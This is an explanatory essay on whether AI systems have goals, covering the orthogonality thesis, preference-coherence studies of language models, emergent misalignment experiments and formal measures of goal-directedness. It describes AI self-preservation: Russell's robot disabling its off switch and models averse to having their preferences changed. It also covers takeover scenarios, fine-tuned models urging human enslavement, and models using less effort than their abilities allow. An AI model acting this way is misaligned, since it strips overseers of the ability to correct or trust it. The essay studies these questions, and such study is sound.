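Jaeger and colleagues deny that machines have goals in a fuller sense, and their argument also has implications for how machines will behave. If algorithms can't fully reproduce the ability to pick out what is relevant, then at some point machines should do worse than organisms when nobody has told them what to look for. This would limit what a machine could do by itself, including any attempt to seize power. But Jaeger and colleagues don't say where that point lies, and an incomplete imitation might be good enough to do a great deal of damage. Language models already handle many vague requests that nobody has turned into a formal problem. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that people did the hard part when they wrote the text the models learned from, since writers mostly mention what is relevant. That may be true, but a machine can still use a sense of relevance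 it got from people.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is concerned with consciousness more than with goals. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that computation is probably not sufficient for consciousness, and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his account, the brain keeps the body alive by constantly predicting and regulating its state, and conscious experience grows out of that task. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

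Seth also warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness go together just because they do in us. Here he differs from Searle in the 2014 review. If a machine can be highly intelligent without being conscious, we can infer little from its lack of consciousness about how capable it will be or what outcomes it will bring about. Seth denies that machines have an inner life, at least for now, but his argument does not affect whether they behave as if they had goals.

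The biological view can also support a warning. Bruiger thinks that trying to build fully autonomous machines may lead engineers to create artificial organisms, which would pursue their own existence, possibly against their programmers' wishes. People who wanted more control through automation would then have less. He doubts that such organisms would be easy to build, because natural selection needed countless generations of dying individuals to produce living ones, and because an organism's cells also maintain themselves, while a machine's parts generally don't.

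A machine could resist its engineers before they got that far. Russell's coffee robot has no metabolism and needs to keep running only so that it can deliver the coffee, but that can be reason enough for it to disable its off switch.

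## Whether goals are independent of intelligence

A more intelligent version of Russell's coffee robot might only find a better way to disable its off switch, or it might conclude that getting coffee doesn't justify resisting its owner. Which is more likely depends on whether greater intelligence changes a machine's goals or only how well it pursues them.

Pinker and Bostrom agree that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. This reassures Pinker, who concludes that a highly intelligent machine need not want power, but worries Bostrom, who concludes that it need not care about people. Both conclusions follow from the premise, so we can't use the premise to decide which of them to act on.

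### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom stated the premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." According to the thesis, if intelligence were plotted along the bottom of a graph and possible goals up the side, more or less every point would describe an agent that could exist. One such agent is a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

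Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. A very simple system couldn't have very complicated goals, because it would lack the memory for them. A goal may also have to affect a system's decisions for the system to count as having it. And an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal could still be very hard, even for people who knew how to build one.

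The thesis is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. One is that every combination of goal and intelligence is equally easy to build. The other is that, among the systems people actually build, a system's intelligence is no evidence about its goals.

Suppose developers build 100 weak AI systems and 100 strong ones. If 10 systems in each group have goals that would lead them to harm people, then intelligence is uncorrelated with having harmful goals. If 10 of the weak systems but only 1 of the strong ones have such goals, then more intelligent systems tend to have better goals. The possibility claim, that a highly intelligent system can have harmful goals, is true in both cases because each includes at least one such system.

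*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who warn about AI defend the possibility claim but then rely on a stronger one, so they may exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom himself rejects the claim about equal ease, because he thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values.

To show that intelligence doesn't entail a wish to dominate, Pinker needs only the claim that an intelligent system could lack that wish. But he also says we shouldn't expect the machines people build to try to dominate. He expects developers to improve a machine's judgement as they increase its power, so his optimism depends on a correlation between intelligence and good goals in those machines.

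The possibility claim is also enough to support Bostrom's warning that we can't count on a superintelligent machine to be kind. Harris predicts that things will probably go wrong, so he needs a stronger claim, that a substantial share of very capable machines will have goals that conflict with ours. That share doesn't have to rise with intelligence, because even if it stays at 10%, the more capable machines will do more damage than the less capable ones.

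### Hume, Kant and the argument from discourse

The idea that we use reason to pursue goals but not to choose them is much older than computers. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell traced it to Aristotle, who said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Hume went further in the eighteenth century and called reason the slave of the passions. As Pinker explained to Russell, Hume meant that reasoning can't supply our goals, not that we should give in to every impulse. In Hume's example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched has not made an error of reasoning.

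John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built the same assumption into the modern theory of rational choice in 1944. Russell pointed out that their theory takes an agent's preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with juice, she pays for coffee, then tea, then juice again, and is three pence poorer with the same drink. The theory rules out her preferences because they are circular, but it allows any consistent preferences, including a preference for paper clips over people.

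Immanuel Kant thought that reason could also rule out ends. He asked whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything. Kant concluded that reason forbids the false promise whatever the man wants. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, read him as holding that more rational beings will see more clearly what is moral and be more strongly motivated to do it. A moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody believes, might likewise expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover that murder is wrong, as it might discover a theorem, and then refrain from murder.

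Bostrom replies that his thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Perhaps some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, but a strong enough desire could override them, or the agent might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, but notes that the man could still be excellent at planning. He could, for example, schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. A machine could similarly be very good at achieving its goals while lacking whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths.

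This defends the claim that such machines are possible, but we can't infer from it how common they will be. If a system learns about morality from the same material as everything else, it might be difficult to give it the ability to plan without also giving it moral understanding.

Pinker accepts Hume's view, but he told Russell that it doesn't take much to get from reasoning to morality. Once we want to persuade other people, and our interests depend on how they treat us, we can't expect them to accept that only our own interests count. There is no logical difference between "me" and "you", so I have to grant you whatever I insist on for myself. He thinks discourse therefore forces people into a kind of impartiality, like the Golden Rule.

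A machine that depended on people for electricity and computer chips would have some reason to bargain on fair terms. But it could argue as if everyone's interests mattered without giving them any weight, just as a mining company's lobbyist can talk about the public good. The argument applies only while the machine needs people. Harris worries about a machine that could take whatever it wanted and so would not need to persuade anyone, though Pinker doubts that anyone could build one. Hume could accept the whole argument, because the machine's motive comes from needing people's cooperation.

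### Two senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence keeps his thesis safe from Kant, but it exposes the case for danger to a different objection. Müller and Cannon reconstruct that case as follows:

1. People may well create superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

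"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" examines the argument that AI threatens human survival because it could become intelligent enough to escape our control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The paper accepts both premises but argues that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including thinking about what is worth doing. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. If the word changes its meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow.

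Müller and Cannon think a machine would need to be able to step back from a task and ask what it is for before it could become dangerous. An adult playing chess with a small child may do this, realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A chess program finds excellent moves, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, so it can't threaten anyone.

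Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. People who fear AI expect such a machine to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and even that it could improve its chances by killing everyone. They don't expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can recognise that its power supply is relevant would fail to recognise that its goals are open to question.

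A 2018 forum post, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, had made a similar objection to Bostrom's book, which it said used "intelligence" in three senses. The post considered it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent good at pondering moral dilemmas and interpreting poetry would think paper clips were the only thing worth pursuing. A commenter replied that some famous intellectuals had held dangerous ideals despite their deep understanding of literature and moral philosophy. This is a good reply, though none of those intellectuals had aims as strange as making paper clips.

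In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives the best answer to Müller and Cannon. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paper-clip machine could think about whether to change its goal, but it could compare goals only by the number of paper clips each would produce. By that standard it will normally keep the goal it has, just as Bostrom's paper-clip machine had a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal.

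In exceptional cases, a machine could reason its way to a new final goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. A more powerful machine captures it and threatens to destroy it, along with every paper clip the captor can find, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paper clips. The machine switches because doing so leads to more paper clips, so the reasoning that changes its final goal still serves the old one.

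He answers the question about AlphaGo+++ similarly. The machine can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad may also be false. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can agree that killing is bad and carry on, since its goal has nothing to do with suffering.

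Häggström points out that moral realism would make us safe only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. But he admits that if it is true, most of his reasoning about the paper-clip machine fails. That reasoning assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like making paper clips, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

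Even the Tall Order might not protect us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligent machine that acted on this might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, since human brains would be an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

Häggström's answer works for a machine with one definite goal, but less well for a machine with several vague, conflicting goals, because such a machine has no single standard for judging them. A woman who values both honesty and kindness may come to value one of them less after thinking about cases where she can't have both. Reflection could likewise change such a machine's goals, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore stronger for machines whose goals are muddled like ours. But they concede that highly capable instrumental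 AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so their argument is not very reassuring.

Häggström also describes a middle position, based on a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. In this picture, a machine's goal changes as the machine reflects, until it settles. It can settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Tall Order is right. The middle position is that there could be a few dozen such goals, in which case designers would have to make sure that a machine starts out near a good one.

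### Whether more capable models prefer the same things

Researchers have no superintelligent machine to test, but they can check whether language models' preferences change as the models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes choose whichever option comes first.

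They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Their version allows for some inconsistency by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both variances are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the numbers from some of the choices and used them to predict others. Good predictions would mean that the choices fit a single ranking.

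The predictions improved as the models became more capable. The researchers measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Circular preferences, like those of the woman with the three drinks, became rarer. Tossing a coin to answer would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

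The rankings of more capable models also resembled one another more closely. This counts against the claim that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated in real systems, at least if we treat these rankings as goals. But it gives little support to Kant. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' rankings became similar because developers trained them on overlapping data. Capability and preferences would then be correlated because both came from training.

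The shared preferences were only partly reassuring. More capable models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI had coercive power, with some exceptions. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with capability. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. That resembles the goal preservation Bostrom predicted, but the study doesn't show that any model would resist such a change. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

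Critics doubt that these answers reveal stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries with and without a neutral answer option. It found a ranking when the format forced a choice, and warns that researchers can create apparent preferences by the way they ask. A person forced to choose between saving a stranger in Peru and one in Chile would also have to name one, even without preferring either.

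In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a more demanding test. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. For an outcome about freedom of protest, the lower steps might restrict where people can protest and the upper steps might protect them from reprisals. If a model prefers the original to some other outcome, it should also prefer the stronger versions to that outcome. They had the model choose between every step of 100 ladders and 30 other outcomes, 20 times for each pair. They counted a ladder as consistent for one of the other outcomes if the model never chose a higher step over that outcome less often than it chose a lower one.

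Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of these comparisons were consistent. When the researchers compared two steps directly, the models picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could identify the better steps. Consistency did not simply rise with model size, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Consistent, reasoning off | Consistent, reasoning on |
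|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning before answering improves coherence more than size does. However, their measure counts a drop from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step as a failure, while a model that ignores the changes and chooses every step equally often passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but its choices varied little from one step to the next. Reasoning also made all three GPT-5.4 models less likely to show a statistically reliable upward trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be indifference to the changes.

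The two studies are compatible, because a model's choices can fit one ranking of a fixed list very well and still become inconsistent when someone alters the items. A good fit also doesn't show how much the ranking affects behaviour. The utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) predicted the held-out choices of seven models with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's preferences depend on the setting in which it is deployed. So the correlation with capability is fairly good evidence about answers to survey questions, but much weaker evidence about final goals.

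### Narrow training with broad effects

Another way to study the link between goals and abilities is to train a model on something narrow and see what else changes. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

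The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this comparison as the crucial one because the code was nearly identical and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

This experiment fairly directly supports the claim that different goals can go with the same intelligence, if we describe goals by conduct. A small amount of extra training determined whether one capable model became malicious or stayed mostly harmless, and its knowledge of what people want didn't prevent the change. The experiment also counts against the claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally easy to build. Anyone who wanted a model that secretly wrote bad code but was otherwise kind would have found that training it to write bad code made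 it behave badly in other ways too.

A possible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Code with hidden security flaws is evidence that its writer means harm, so training on it moves the model towards imitating that kind of writer on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this using a pattern in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly malicious answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

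Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies by question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which answers will get worse. This also suggests that the narrow training draws on something the model had already learned.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared after a model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In a version of the experiment with medical training data, early stopping kept models from becoming broadly untruthful in 67 per cent of cases.

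Careful developers can therefore prevent much of the problem, as Pinker would expect. But larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and susceptibility in the medical experiment. If that pattern holds, developers will need to take more care as their models become more capable.

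## What counts as having a goal, and how one could tell

More capable language models give more orderly answers about their preferences, but their stated preferences often differ from their behavior. To decide whether either one reveals a model's goals, we need to know what having a goal requires. Searle thought it requires consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that doesn't involve consciousness and that anyone can check from outside. Several formal definitions used in AI research start from his criterion.

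### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's 1971 paper *Intentional Systems* uses the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose a woman is playing against it and wants to predict its next move.

A chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move from any of three stances described by Dennett. From the physical stance, she calculates the move from the laws of physics and the state of every circuit. This would work in principle, but it would take longer than her lifetime. From the design stance, she ignores the circuits, assumes they work as designed, and works from the program. If the program looks four moves ahead and counts a queen as worth nine pawns, she can follow the same rules with pencil and paper and eventually find its move. From the intentional stance, she ignores the program as well and assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and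 will choose a sensible move. If it is in check and only one reply avoids losing at once, she can predict that reply in seconds, as she could with a human opponent.

The quicker methods rest on riskier assumptions. If the program has a bug, the woman may have to go back to the design stance, and if someone has spilled coffee into the computer, to the physical one. The intentional stance also gives vaguer predictions as the program improves. A beginner can predict that a strong program will probably win, but not which moves it will make.

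Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires amounts to being predictable by people who attribute them to you, so successful prediction is more than just evidence of them. On his account, a chess program wants to win to the extent that people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does.

### Whether a thermostat has goals

An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as having goals. We can predict what a thermostat will do by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes whatever its sensor registers. Dennett himself pointed out that we could even treat a lectern as a perfectly rational being that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay where it is.

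Imagining that the lectern has a desire adds nothing, he argued, because anyone who knows that furniture stays put can already predict everything the lectern will do. He was willing to grant the thermostat beliefs and desires of a very thin kind, and denied that there is any sharp line between it and us. But the thermostat has so few connections to the world that nothing in the device itself makes its goal about heat. If an engineer connects it to a float and a tap instead of a thermometer and a boiler, it will control the level of water in a tank. If the engineer instead keeps the heating system and adds a camera, a fuel gauge and a way to order more oil, very few other jobs will fit the device, and the description "wants the house warm" will help us predict much more of what it will do.

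In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such goals are more than a convenient fiction. A striped picture might be made of 10,000 black or white dots, with 100 of them the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits. Listing only the positions of the 100 exceptions takes about 1,400 bits, plus a few for the rule that gives the stripes. The stripes are really there, although the picture doesn't match them perfectly, because a description that ignores them is much longer. Likewise, "it tries to win, apart from these blunders" is a much shorter account of a thousand games of chess than a list of all the moves.

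Two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own list of exceptions. Dennett accepted that sometimes nothing would settle which was right. This is a significant concession, because the two descriptions may match on everything a machine has done so far but differ on what it will do next.

### Changing the world to see what happens

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, discuss an earlier definition that uses compression in much this way and raise two problems with it. First, the description of a single choice between two options is so short that no goal could shorten it. Second, the definition considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do in other circumstances. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

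They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (the rule that gives an action for each situation) when its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

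A wind-up toy that always heads right would do as well as the mouse. To tell them apart, we have to change the situation.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | The mouse chooses | The toy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, slips 1 time in 4 | 70% | 30% | right | right |
| Cheese usually on the left, slips 1 time in 4 | 30% | 70% | left | right |
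| Cheese usually on the right, slips 3 times in 4 | 30% | 70% | left | right |

In the last case, once the mouse has had time to learn about the ice, it heads away from the cheese in order to slide into it. The toy gets the cheese only when its surroundings happen to suit it. The test works only if the mouse can find out what has changed, so a system that fails may have a goal but not know about the change.

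By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reward. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. This partly supports Searle's view that a machine's goals are really its makers' goals, although here the maker may be an automatic training procedure instead of a person.

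A language model is harder to classify. Its weights don't change while people use it, but it can respond to what it reads. If a user tells it that the heater now cools, it can advise switching the heater off. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a graded scale. The paper describes a language model as adapting to context but having learned only correlations between prompts and responses. It ranks the model below a robotic gripper, which it credits with a model of how its own movements affect objects. That ranking seems too low for a language model that runs the code it has written, reads the error message and tries something else.

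### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

Dennett's idea can also give a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we predict a system's actions by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their simplest example there is no ice, and a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability. Suppose its goal is worth +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The hypothesis that it pursues this goal predicts

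P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β stands for how competently it does so. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. If β is 0.69, it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and as β grows the figure approaches 100 per cent. The measure uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a random guess. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this is

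(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could count such a mouse as negatively goal-directed instead.

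The wind-up toy's score depends heavily on the situation. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the toy scores 0. If the cheese is always on the right, it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse. Easy goals also provide little evidence that a system is pursuing them. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for that goal fell, even though the system pursued it perfectly every time, because aimless behaviour became more likely to reach it too.

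Their measure also does not reliably distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose a mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse will then score at least as high for wanting the lever down as for wanting the cheese. Someone who watched a machine gather money could not tell from this score whether it wanted the money or something that money buys.

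To tell whether a system has a goal, it can help to make one of its actions useless for reaching that goal and see whether it still takes the action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

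So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but the task didn't fully explain its attraction to keys. The percentages fit two explanations. The model might have a slight goal of collecting keys, perhaps from reading about games in which keys always matter, or it might have reasoned carelessly about whether this key was needed.

### How hard language models try

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

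(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 18 if it measured as well as it can. It actually reaches 17, so it scores 2/3, having gained two of the three centimetres available above the random average. A model that measures less accurately and can reach only 16.5 centimetres scores 1 if it reaches that height.

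To estimate the best result the model could achieve, the researchers broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. They then simulated how it would have done on the whole task if it had performed every part as well as it did alone. They used four tasks in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two |
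| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same by moving the blocks, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

Measurements carry no penalty but are inaccurate. A single measurement of a 10-centimetre block is off by more than 1 centimetre about a third of the time, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error. Everitt and his team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

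No model fully used its abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

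Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

The companies have since replaced all eight models, and the study left out models trained to reason at length because those models often made up the environment's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between ability and effort still helps in judging Harris's argument, since a very capable machine that pursues its goals half-heartedly will do less to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues add that many ethical principles depend on such restraint. Making money is good, for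 example, but not by every available means.

But "half-hearted" may be the wrong description. As the researchers point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. If a model takes only one measurement, we can't tell from the blocks alone whether it is making a poor attempt at a tall tower or an excellent attempt at a reasonably tall tower in very few steps.

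### One behaviour, many goals

The same behavior can fit different goals, or none. A mother who loses at chess to her young son may have wanted to win but played badly, wanted to lose and done so skillfully, or not cared and moved the pieces out of habit. Her moves could be the same in all three cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the point precisely. They describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. If the agent were perfectly rational, we could work back from its policy to a reward that the policy maximises. If we don't know how rational it is, we have to infer p and R together, and for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner leads from one to the other. Three extreme pairs always fit. For a mouse that always moves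 towards cheese, they are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for moving towards cheese, 0 for moving away |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for moving towards cheese, 0 for moving away |
| Ignores the reward and always moves towards cheese | 0 for everything |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy.

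Simplicity doesn't rule out these odd pairs, even though scientists usually use it to choose between theories that fit the same facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. The three odd pairs need only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "reward whatever this policy does", so they are about as short as possible.

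A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include her mistakes. In one experiment, people were asked about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the prices they then offered for goods varied with those digits, more for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from how they go wrong needs figures for this effect and hundreds of others. If it takes 1,300 bits and the odd pairs take about 1,010, choosing the simplest account means choosing an odd pair. The realistic account also has an opposite, in which the person hates everything we think she wants and is extremely bad at avoiding it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more bits, so the two accounts are almost equally simple.

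The mirror image describes the same behaviour, so it is harmless if we only want to predict the person. It becomes dangerous if we use its inferred reward to instruct a more competent machine, which might then bring about everything she hates.

The different accounts of the mother lead to different predictions. After chess lessons, if her wishes stay the same, she will start winning if she wanted to win and lose more convincingly if she wanted to lose. Developers face a similar problem when they make a model more capable. Pinker's hope and Harris's fear both concern what a system will do once it gets better at reaching its goals, but its earlier behaviour may fit several goals that would lead it to act differently once it improves.

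People work out one another's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the paper calls "normative assumptions". For instance, we assume that a man who burns his hand on a pan did not want to. The formal measures also contain assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if its goal may concern its own actions. They warn that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the problem by looking at goals about outcomes in the world, which excludes the reward for "whatever this policy does". That choice is sensible, but the observed behaviour doesn't require it.

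We can't safely rely on the assumptions that work for people when we judge a machine's goals. We know what its developers rewarded, but Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system may not adopt the reward it was trained on as its goal.

### Evidence from inside

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a machine, which they can't do with a person. In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how someone who knew nothing about a man's mind could work out his beliefs and desires. Davidson allowed only facts about the man's behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about him. Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes Davidson's restriction. A machine that compares outcomes and one that follows a fixed list of responses could behave identically but would look different inside.

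In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should use this access to identify a system's attitudes towards propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and the attitudes include believing it, wanting it and supposing it for the sake of argument. Much existing work looks instead for concepts, by finding which patterns of activity in a network go with things like cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers thinks this isn't enough, because a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know the attitude, since a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

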